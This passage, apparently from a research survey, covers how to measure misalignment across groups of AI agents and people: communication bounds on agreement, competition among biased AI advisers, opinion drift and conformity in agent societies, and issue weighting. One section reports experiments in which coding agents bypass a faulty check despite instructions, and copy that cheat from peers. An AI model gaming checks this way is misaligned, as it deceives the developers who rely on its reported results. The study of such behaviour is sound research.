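This standard is much stricter than an average, because the whole group fails if any one pair remains too far apart on any one objective. It therefore avoids the dilution that affects the overall score, but it also treats every objective as equally important, since the definition contains no weights.

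Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires the agents to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The logarithm reflects precision, since each additional bit can halve the range in which a number might lie. Narrowing it to an eighth of its original width takes three bits, and to a thousandth about ten. The cost grows with M because, in the worst case, settling one objective reveals nothing about the others, so every objective needs its own exchange. It grows with N² because every pair has to agree. Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the paper, obtains this factor by adding up the cost for all the pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the cost.

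The growth with N² is less of a concern if AI systems only need to agree with people, not with one another. One person and 99 AI systems form 4,950 pairs, but only 99 of them include the person. Requiring agreement only with people doesn't reduce the growth with M, because somebody still has to settle each objective.

Whether this much communication is practical depends on whether the agents are computers or people. With 1,000 agents, 100 objectives, an ε of 0.01, and the formula's unstated constant taken as 1, the total is about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, which computers can exchange in seconds. People answering yes-or-no questions would each have to give more than 660,000 answers. The number of objectives, M, could also be far higher than 100. Nayebi considers a separate objective for every state of the world, which could make M astronomically large, and concludes from this that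 encoding "all human values" is intractable.

Agreement is nevertheless always possible in principle, through a procedure Nayebi describes that uses at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. For certain kinds of procedure, the upper and lower bounds share the term MN²D, apart from a factor for how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. But doubling the number of agents multiplies the lower bound by four and the second term of the upper bound by 128. The bounds are therefore far apart in large groups, although the paper describes them as closely matched, and the number of messages many agents need to reach agreement remains quite uncertain.

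The lower bound assumes better conditions than any real group has. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message intact and never misreport their beliefs. They do not have to start from shared beliefs, as some earlier work on agreement requires, but each knows what kinds of information the others may hold. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard to reach even under these conditions, it can only be harder for real agents. That argument is sound for the worst case, but it does not show that a typical disagreement, such as one over a home assistant, is close to the worst case.

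Limited computing power makes agreement even harder to reach when the agents' beliefs differ only about something rare. In one class of procedures that Nayebi studies, agents learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples. If the difference concerns a state with a probability of one in a million, they may need about a million samples to notice it. Nayebi constructs cases in which the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states. The paper also includes an example with two agents, a single objective and a generous ε of 0.5, where the upper bound on the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This bound applies to one procedure, in which limited agents imitate ideal reasoners, and a different procedure might need far fewer steps.

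A more basic limitation is that all the agents share the same function f for each objective and differ only in what they know or believe, which messages can settle. If Mira thinks the assistant's recordings are likely to leak and Jonas thinks they are safe, evidence about leaks can bring their expectations together. But if both know exactly how safe the recordings are and she still wants them deleted while he wants them kept, more information won't settle the conflict. They could agree on the expected value of every f and still have a conflict value of 1. Nayebi's framework therefore measures how hard it is to resolve disagreements that information can resolve, and these can be easy to resolve even when the parties' goals are incompatible.

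Nayebi proposes several ways around the barriers. The main one is to align AI systems with a small set of values on which consensus is feasible. Nayebi suggests corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, as a candidate for such a set. Other proposals are to delegate some decisions, reveal objectives gradually, and concentrate testing on the parts of the state space where mistakes are most dangerous. Agents may also need to agree only on the best action, not the exact value of every option.

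A short list of vital objectives fits well with the separate threshold for vital issues, and it raises the same difficulty about who draws up the list. A short list also leaves less room for trades. In the trading example, the two parties could each get 91% of what they wanted because there were two issues and they ranked them differently. With only one issue, they would have had nothing to trade. They also never had to agree about either issue, only about who would decide which. A group that can make such deals may need far less agreement than Nayebi's standard requires.

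### Competition among misaligned AI systems

A person may also do well without any AI system that shares their preferences. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) analyse a user who can consult several AI systems with different aims. They show that competition between the systems can give the user nearly the same benefit as a perfectly aligned system would, if the user's preferences are close to a weighted mix of the systems' preferences.

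The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems made or sponsored by drug companies. Each system favours drugs that help the patient, but it also favours its own company's drugs. The following figures are invented. Each system scores a drug by its benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the system's own company makes the drug.

| Drug | Benefit to the patient | Company A's system | Company B's system | Company C's system | Average of the systems |
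|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Every system recommends its own company's drug, so two of the three give the doctor bad advice. Averaging the three systems' preferences gives each drug the same bonus of 0.1, so the resulting ranking matches the patient's interest. The doctor's preferences therefore equal this average, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

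Formally, the condition requires that for every action and every state of the world:

|s₁U₁ + s₂U₂ + … + sₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ e

Here u is the user's utility and U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of the k AI systems. The shares s₁ to sₖ cannot be negative and add up to at most 1, c is a constant, and e is the error of the mix. The shares need not be equal, and the user doesn't have to know them.

Biases cancel only if they point in different directions. Suppose the patient would do best with no drug, at a benefit of 0.65. No company earns money from that option, so none of the systems adds a bonus to it, and the average now puts drug A first. Adding more drug companies would shrink each drug's bonus in the average but not remove it. A bias that all providers share, such as a wish to keep users engaged for longer, would remain however many providers entered the market.

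The condition requires only that a suitable mix exists, so Collina and colleagues need a further argument to show that the user benefits from it. The simplest of their three main results concerns a user who evaluates all the systems and then picks the best one. If this user ended up much worse off than with a perfectly aligned system, any provider could switch to offering what an aligned system would offer, and the user would choose it. In a Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own system, every provider must like the present outcome at least as well as that alternative. The present outcome must therefore also rank at least as high under a mix of the providers' preferences. Because some mix nearly matches the user's own preferences, the user loses at most 2e compared with having a perfectly aligned system.

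The other two results cover users who consult all the systems before deciding. If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best possible decision, and the mix is exact, competing systems also lead the user to that decision in every equilibrium. A user who reports beliefs truthfully and sometimes makes mistakes also does nearly as well as possible, under a condition on how the user's information overlaps with the systems'.

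Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA to test whether suitable mixes exist in practice. OpinionQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel on issues such as race, gender and climate. It includes individual people's answers and the distribution of answers from nine language models. For each of several surveys, Collina and colleagues sampled 50 respondents at random and looked for the mix of models that best matched each person. They fitted each model's share of the mix on some of the questions and measured the error on the others.

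The best mix of models with non-negative shares consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model did. It usually did at least as well as a plain average, and the error generally fell as more models became available. A mix fitted to one set of questions could still have done worse on another.

The test still does not show that the theorems' condition holds. The theorems require the mix to be close to the user's preferences for every action and every state, but the test measured the average squared error over questions. A mix could do well on average and be badly wrong about the question a person cares about most. The scoring also rewards hedging. If a person picks one of three answers, a model that puts all its probability on a different answer has a squared error of 2, while one that divides its probability equally among all three has an error of 0.67. Mixing several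 models spreads out their answers, so some of the improvement may come from hedging rather than from more accurate predictions of the person's opinions.

Two further tests varied a prompt to create 100 differently biased versions of a language model. In one, the versions rated 1,000 moral scenarios, and the target was the same model's ratings under the original prompt, which stood in for a human user. In the other, the versions rated films, and the target was the average rating from real viewers. With all 100 versions, the best mix had about 52% less error than the best single version on the moral scenarios and 75% less on the films. A plain average did worse than the best single version on the films, so the choice of shares can matter a lot.

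Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, with up to six AI systems and a few possible states and actions. The user never did worse than the theory predicted and often did much better. In most of the cases they considered, the user did significantly better with two systems than with one. The more closely some mix of the systems' preferences matched the user's, the better the user did.

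The pairwise conflict model would miss this benefit because it would score the doctor's conflict with each system separately. Those scores would be the same whether the systems competed or one company had bought the others and kept all three running. But the doctor's prospects would be very different, because a single owner could not lose the doctor to a rival.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylised. It assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute, and two of the three results also assume that the user makes the best possible use of the systems. The most important limitation for measuring misalignment in a population is that the model has only one user, or many users with identical preferences. The doctor's patients may disagree about how much risk or discomfort a treatment is worth, so a mix that matches one patient may not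 match another. Collina and colleagues leave open whether a single market could serve them all.

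## Simulations and experiments with groups of agents

Kierans and colleagues calculated scores for invented populations whose goals, weights and conflict values they set themselves. Other researchers let AI agents interact, sometimes in groups that included people, and recorded how their views or conduct changed. Only these interaction studies can test the model's assumption that measuring goals once is enough.

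### Five simulations of the pairwise conflict model

In each simulation, Kierans and colleagues changed one or two inputs and recalculated the score. Every agent had a goal in every area.

| What varied | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of issue areas | Three goals per area, assigned at random; all weights and conflict values 1 | Scores varied widely in small populations, then settled at the same level however many areas there were |
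| Number of goals | Four areas; otherwise the same | More goals gave a higher score |
| Weight of one group | One to four areas with two or four goals each; the holders of one goal in one area cared less and less about it | The overall score fell, but by less when there were more areas |
| Distribution of goals | 1,000 agents and one area; the share holding one goal varied and the rest split evenly | The score peaked when all goals were equally common |
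| Level of conflict | 120 agents with random weights from 0.25 to 0.75; one conflict value for each area | The score rose with the average conflict across areas, however that average came about |

All five results follow from the formula. The simulations therefore check the code, and they provide no evidence about real agents.

With k goals assigned at random, the expected score in any area is (k − 1)/k, which explains why more goals gave a higher score. Averaging over more areas doesn't change the expected score, and a larger population only brings each run closer to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that misalignment in complex systems becomes more predictable as the number of agents grows. But the simulation assigned each goal independently, and the goals of agents that influence one another may not be independent.

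The weight simulation is just as easy to work out by hand. In an area with two equally common goals, the score is 0.5 × √w, where w is the weight of the group that cares less. Lowering w from 1 to 0.25 halves the score. Kierans and colleagues write that a weight of zero for one group effectively eliminates misalignment in the area, but this is true only with two goals. With four equally common goals, the other three groups still conflict, so the score falls only from 0.75 to 0.375.

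For the distribution of goals, let p be the share of agents who hold the first of k goals, with the rest split evenly among the other goals. In a large population the score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)²/(k − 1). With three goals, the score is 0.5 when no agent holds the first goal, peaks at 0.67 when a third do, and falls to 0 when all do.

The last simulation shows most directly how a single score can hide high conflict in one area. Its expected score is the average conflict value multiplied by (k − 1)/k and by the average combined weight, which is about 0.49 for weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. With two goals per area (k = 2), two areas with conflict values of 0 and 1 therefore score about 0.12 overall, the same as two areas at 0.5 each. Kierans and colleagues describe this as a holistic view of misalignment. The same averaging made total conflict over hitting pedestrians look minor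 in the driving example.

They propose applying the model to existing simulations in which agents interact. None of the following experiments applied it, but several used measures close enough to show what would happen to the score.

### Opinions that move during discussion

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten AI agents discuss government subsidies for electric cars. All ten ran on the same language model, but each had a starting stance between −1 (against subsidies) and 1 (in favour) and a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubted that electric cars were practical. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the others' previous statements, wrote a new one and answered six survey questions, from which the researchers calculated its stance. In a control condition, the agents answered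 the survey repeatedly and remembered their own answers, but neither read nor wrote statements.

The table shows the spread of stances (their standard deviation) after 20 rounds. On electric cars, it began at 0.47.

| Model | Electric cars, with discussion | Electric cars, no discussion | Four-day week, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
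| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

For every model, the agents' stances were closer together after the discussion than before it, but the size of the change varied widely. If conflict values grow with the square of the distance between two stances and weights stay fixed, the area score would fall by roughly 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 41% for Claude Sonnet 5, although both populations started from the same personas.

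The control shows that discussion did not always cause the change. Claude Opus 5 agents converged about as much when they only answered the survey as when they also held discussions. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart without discussion, so a before-and-after comparison would greatly understate how much discussion kept them aligned. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended up further apart with discussion than without it.

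Discussion had a clearer effect on agents with firmer views. In another version, five agents strongly supported subsidies and five strongly opposed them. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. With discussion, all the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still ended on their assigned side, but only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did.

The pattern largely held on a second issue, whether a four-day working week should become standard. The models ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83), though the differences between them were smaller. Both issues concern economic policy, each population ran on a single model, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated each condition only three to five times. The study also gives little evidence about how divisions begin, since agents that started neutral never split into camps.

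Drift on one issue may be a poor predictor of drift on another. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how agents responded to their peers on 56 values. The size of the shift varied sharply between values and depended heavily on which agents could see each other's output.

### Consensus against the agents' own leanings

A fall in the score need not mean that the agents have settled on something they would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw which opinion every other agent supported and then chose its own. The chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed this formula:

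P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, h is the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of its tendency to conform. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When β is large and h is small, a group can keep its existing majority opinion even if the model leans toward the other one.

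Agents running Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they began evenly divided. When 45 of the 50 agents began with "biological sex classification", virtually every run ended there. Agents running the same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority. The researchers estimated that a group could get stuck on the opinion it would otherwise lean against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and in about 30% with the ChatGPT model they tested. The agents did not remember their previous opinions, which may have made them conform more than agents with a memory would.

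When the agents all hold the same opinion, the area score among them is 0, whichever opinion it is. A person who holds the first opinion would fully agree with a group that shares it and fully conflict with a group that holds the second, so only the person–AI part of the score distinguishes the two groups.

Group size can also change the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word out of two. Llama agents leaned towards one word when tested alone, but groups of six or more moved to the other. Given "her" and "his", two models converged on "her" and two on "his", although their individual leanings were nearly identical. Scoring agents from separate interviews could therefore miss both that they reach agreement and which option they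 agree on.

### How a neighbour's conduct changes an agent's own

Interaction can change how agents behave as well as the opinions they state. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents received programming tasks with a faulty automated check that no honest solution could pass. They were instructed not to bypass the check, and they could report the fault instead.

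In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In these networks, the spread of cheating determined which agents had a cheating neighbour, so the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat.

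These figures are another example of how headcount can distort the area score. Suppose "keep to the rule" and "pass the check by any means" are mutually exclusive goals, all weights are 1, and an agent's conduct reveals its goal.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated | Conflict among the agents | Conflict with a developer who wants the rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
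| An accepted cheat | 94% | 0.11 | 0.94 |

With one developer and a thousand agents, the area score would stay near 0.1 in both cases, even though the developer would agree with almost every agent in the first case and conflict with almost every agent in the second.

It is less clear that the agents' goals changed. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may have signalled permission, or may simply have shown the agents a method that worked. In the second case, their goals may have been the same all along. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record stated that an audit had reversed its acceptance (68%, against 96%), which supports the first explanation. But 68% is still a majority, which supports the second.

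The evidence on lasting change is mixed too. On a new task in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second task.

The agents' behavior depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for about 80% of all the agents, copied readily. This difference between developers may not hold generally. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating spreads between agents, but Vaid notes that in their tests an earlier Claude model copied far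 more often than a GPT model. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty check, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of them, so the experiments don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while their reasoning conflicts. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with three AI agents that all recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. Each gives a different explanation of how the drug works, and no two of the explanations can both be true. If an observer recorded only the recommendations, every conflict value would be 0.

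Wang and Yang therefore score the reasoning of each pair of agents that chose the majority answer. Software splits each explanation into steps and finds the closest match for every step in the other agent's explanation. A match counts as −1 if the two steps contradict each other, and otherwise as their similarity in meaning, which is at most 1. For agents i and j:

pair score = ½ × (average best match for i's steps + average best match for j's steps)

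The final score is the average over pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unlike in the pairwise conflict model, a higher score means more alignment.

Three agents running Qwen 2.5 72B answered about 500 questions from each of two medical test sets, first separately and then after a round of debate. On MedThink-Bench, the harder set, debate lowered the share of contradictory steps between agents from 14.4% to 5.4%. But the similarity of their explanations also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769, and the combined score fell from 0.896 to 0.881. On MedQA, the combined score barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.892. A smaller test on MedThink-Bench with Llama 3.3 70B showed a larger decline than with Qwen.

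The drop in contradictions may come from the questions that the score leaves out. After the debate, no two agents agreed on an answer to 14.2% of the MedThink-Bench questions, up from 5.6% before it. Counting all of these as total contradictions raises the contradiction rate after debate to 18.8%, higher than among agents that never debated. The combined score still falls with this correction.

A low score is also weak evidence of conflict. Wang and Yang examined the 50 lowest-scoring MedThink-Bench cases in which the agents had debated and still reached the correct answer. The agents cited conflicting facts in only one case. They took different but compatible routes to the answer in 18, and in 15 an agent had adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning. Three medically trained annotators rated a separate set of 50 pairs, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the score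 (0.26), partly because nearly all the pairs scored high.

The rules of the debate made a larger difference than the debate itself. When each agent had to cite a medical fact for every claim and state whether it agreed with the others' claims, the combined score on MedThink-Bench rose to 0.953. Accuracy did not improve, so well-aligned reasoning can still be wrong.

### People and AI agents in the same group

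Two experiments mixed people with AI agents. In the first, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, players were randomly paired, and each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape. They earned more when their sentences were more similar. Across all conditions, 127 people took part.

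Agreement did not rise or fall steadily with the number of AI agents. The average similarity of the final descriptions was 0.70 in a group of people only, 0.75 with three AI agents, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with twelve and 0.73 with eighteen. The groups with three and eighteen AI agents had similar scores, but the scores do not show who adapted to whom. With three, the AI agents appeared to adapt to the people, and the group described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit. With eighteen, the people adapted to the AI agents and wrote about triangles and squares. They also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three did.

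These results are tentative because Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition, and the last group included only six people. The model mattered here too, since similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53 when the eight AI agents ran on a weaker version of the same model.

The second experiment had the opposite result for evenly mixed groups. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged 25 positions in a grid and, over eight rounds, passed statements between neighbours about whether red meat causes disease. The final polarization, measured as the variance of opinions coded −1, 0 or 1, was 0.45 with people only, 0.36 with AI agents only and 0.20 with equal numbers of each.

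However, Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed versions only once. Even after 21 runs, the average for AI agents alone had an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.49, so a single run is weak evidence. Participants also had to choose and rewrite the statement their neighbours would most likely accept, rather than state their own view. When the researchers asked AI agents for their own opinions instead, polarization was 0.57. The wording of the task therefore changed the result almost as much as replacing half the people with AI agents did.

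### From the laboratory to deployment

AI agents are unreliable stand-ins for people in studies of such conflicts, although having them play all the people would be cheaper. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave AI agents about 1,200 personas drawn from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The agents, running on three models, held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Only 2% to 7% of the personas drifted from their values over repeated conversations, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start.

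The low rate of drift seems at odds with the large shifts in the electric car discussions, but the studies used different models and measures. Atif and colleagues tracked two broad dimensions of values, and an agent could keep the same position on both while changing its mind about a particular policy. The failure at the outset is the greater problem for measuring misalignment, because a conflict score for a simulated town would describe the goals the models expressed, which may not be those of the town's residents.

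The experiments give good reason to treat a misalignment score for interacting AI agents as temporary and specific to one model. Anyone reporting such a score should state which model the agents ran on, how many agents there were, and what they had seen of one another's views and work. A score measured before the agents interact may be badly out of date afterwards.

The two mixed experiments differ from conflicts between people and AI systems in deployment. The people earned money for matching their partners or were told to look for common ground, and they had little to lose if the AI agents' wording prevailed. They didn't depend on an AI agent for anything they needed, such as a loan, a diagnosis or the privacy of their home. They also couldn't switch an agent off or complain to its maker, as Mira could if the assistant kept her recordings. The experiments therefore leave out the unequal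 power that makes some real conflicts serious.

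## Measuring how much people and AI systems care about an issue

Weights are the hardest input to measure in the pairwise conflict model. People can say what they want fairly easily, but nobody can observe how much they care. A survey respondent can call every issue extremely important, and two people who tick the same box may mean different things by it.

Anyone who expects their answers to have consequences also has a reason to exaggerate how much they care. An agent that raises its weight from 0.25 to 1 doubles all its pair scores in that area, because the score scales with the square root of the weight. Residents who wanted their council to deal with parking first could move it up the list by claiming to care more about it. Kierans and colleagues avoided this problem in their examples by estimating the weights themselves or taking them from penalties.

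### Ratings, bundles and votes

The simplest method is to ask people to rate each issue. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, point out that ratings never require respondents to make trade-offs. Some people also answer as their party would expect. A Democrat who cares little about abortion may still report strong support for abortion rights, and the rating then can't distinguish that person from someone who would march for them.

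A second method is to have people choose between bundles that mix several issues. Suppose Mira would accept a living room three degrees colder to have her recordings deleted, but not one five degrees colder. Deletion is then worth between three and five degrees to her. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) apply this method to whole lives in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They gave a broadly representative sample of Americans, and the language model GPT-5.4, pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves, to learn how much features such as income, longevity and working conditions matter. Exaggerating is harder with this method because every choice means giving something up. But the method measures only how much people care about one issue relative to another, so Mira might care a great deal about both heating and privacy, or hardly at all about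 either.

A single choice also doesn't show how strong a preference is. The same problem arises for language models, which are often trained on people's choices between two answers. A standard method assumes that the chance of choosing the better answer depends on how much better it is, multiplied by a sensitivity that is the same for everyone. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets the sensitivity vary and infers its distribution from the pattern of choices. This improved overall performance by 11.2 points on one small model. However, consistent choices are an imperfect sign of caring, since someone who always picks tea over coffee may not mind much when there is only coffee.

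In quadratic voting, people receive a fixed budget of credits and buy votes for or against each proposal. One vote on a proposal costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. With a flat price, a person would do best to spend everything on the one issue that mattered most. With the rising price, it pays to spread votes in proportion to concern. For a budget of 100 credits and m issues, the ideal number of votes on issue k is:

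votes on issue k = 10 × vₖ ÷ √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₘ²)

Here vₖ is how much the person values each vote on issue k. Someone who cares only about gun control and the minimum wage, and three times as much about gun control, would ideally buy 9.5 votes on gun control and 3.2 on the minimum wage. Rounded down to whole votes, 9 and 3, these cost 90 credits.

### A test against donations and letters

Cavaillé and colleagues tested which of these methods best predicted what people did. In October 2018, they asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and paid parental leave. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. The first was a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The second multiplied the answer on that scale by a five-point rating of personal importance. The third was quadratic voting with 100 credits.

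Respondents then learned that 40 of them would win $100, and decided how much of any prize to give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 respondents returned for more tasks, including writing to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

On the plain scale, answers about gun control clustered at strong support, which included both people who donated a lot and people who gave nothing. Quadratic voting separated these two groups much better. It predicted both kinds of donation significantly better than the plain scale, and its estimated link with behaviour in the later tasks was at least twice as strong. Adding the importance rating to the plain scale strengthened the link by at most half in those later tasks, and the improvement was not statistically distinguishable from zero on any task. The later tasks had too few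 participants to establish that quadratic voting predicted behaviour better than the importance rating.

Cavaillé and colleagues also report drawbacks of quadratic voting. It required a 90-second instruction video, and 6% of respondents dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. A budget that is too tight can lead people to take votes from an issue more or less at random. And two people who each buy three votes for a proposal may not care about it equally.

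The votes in this experiment did not affect policy, so respondents had no policy reason to exaggerate. The results are good evidence that a budget reduces careless or partisan exaggeration, but weaker evidence about people who know that their weights will set priorities. Someone who knows this could put all 100 credits on one issue and rely on others to give weight to the rest.

### The same two people with free and fixed weights

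A fixed budget can change which issue appears most contested. Suppose two voters, Ana and Ben, want incompatible policies on both gun control and the minimum wage. The invented weights below are listed in that order.

| How they give weights | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Gun control score | Minimum wage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Freely, then divided by each person's total | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
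| Anew, with a total of 1 to divide | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The minimum wage is the more contested issue when Ana and Ben choose their weights freely, but gun control is more contested when they have to divide a total weight of 1 between the two issues. In both cases, Ana puts gun control first and Ben puts the minimum wage first. But Ana had rated both issues near the top of the scale when she could weight them freely, and with a fixed total she has to show that gun control matters four times as much to her.

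The ranking changes because the answers are new. With two people, rescaling the weights alone cannot change it. In the middle row, dividing Ana's weights by 1.9 and Ben's by 1.6 multiplies both scores by 0.57, so the ranking stays the same.

With a third person, rescaling the weights can be enough to change which issue ranks higher. Suppose Carl shares Ben's goals but hardly cares about either issue, with weights of 0.02 for gun control and 0.01 for the minimum wage. With free weights, the minimum wage is still slightly ahead, at 0.332 against 0.326. If an observer divides each person's weights by their total, Carl's become 0.67 and 0.33, which gives him as much total weight as each of the other two. Gun control then moves ahead, at 0.357 against 0.305.

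Free weights therefore record how much people care overall, but people can inflate them. Fixed totals show people's priorities but hide the difference between Carl and Ana. They also make the score fall as the number of areas grows, which is why Kierans and colleagues rejected them. A quadratic budget reduces that effect without removing it. If weights are votes divided by 10, two people who disagree completely about ten equally important issues score about 0.3, compared with 0.1 when weights must add up to 1. An observer who can use both methods should report whether they rank the issues in the same order.

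### Weights in voting advice

Voting advice applications are a practical use of issue weights. They compare a voter's positions with those of the parties and recommend the closest match. In a salience-weighted proximity model, "salience" means how important the voter finds an issue, and the match is:

congruence = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢ|, summing over the issues

Here wᵢ is the voter's weight for issue i, xᵢ is the voter's position and zᵢ is the party's. Suppose one party is 1 point from a voter on immigration and 6 points away on climate, while a second party is 4 points away on immigration and 2 on climate. If the voter's weights are 5 for immigration and 1 for climate, the first party scores −11 and the second scores −22, so the voter prefers the first. With the weights reversed, the scores are −31 and −14, and the voter prefers the second. Unlike in the pairwise conflict model, a party's indifference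 to an issue can't reduce the measured disagreement, because only the voter's weights count.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether a general-purpose language model gives similar advice. They used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate and growth, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers, without personal details such as age and education, and asked it to name the party each person should vote for. They compared its choices with those of the proximity model, which took party positions from a survey of experts.

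Gemini and the proximity model agreed for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with about 19% for the proximity model, and the far-left Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. It also rarely recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left–right scale. When the two disagreed, they usually still chose parties on the same side of that scale. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to voters whom the proximity model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Most of the voters who were matched with Die Linke by the proximity model but not by Gemini were recommended the centre-left SPD instead. When the researchers repeated the exercise, 85% of voters got the same party and the overall shares barely changed, so chance does not explain the tilt towards the AfD.

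Compared with how people had actually voted, Gemini's advice moved just over half of them closer to their party on the three issues and moved about 12% of them further away. The gains were largest for people with little education or little interest in politics.

This agreement doesn't show how well Gemini used the weights. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that it may have placed the parties differently from the experts or applied its own view of which issues matter. A direct test would keep a voter's positions fixed and change only the importance ratings. The benchmark is also flawed because an issue rated "not important at all" has a weight of 1, so it still counts a fifth as much as one rated "very important".

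Other systems have a language model turn a person's description of their preferences into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether such numbers fit one stable scale in dollars and finds that they are inconsistent. Until they become more consistent, asking people for the weights directly is safer.

### Inferring what a language model cares about

A driving simulator's penalties can supply weights for a self-driving car, but a language model has no similar list of penalties. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices to infer what models value. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order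 of the options.

From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning how much the model appears to value it. They treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities fits the choices well, the preferences are incoherent.

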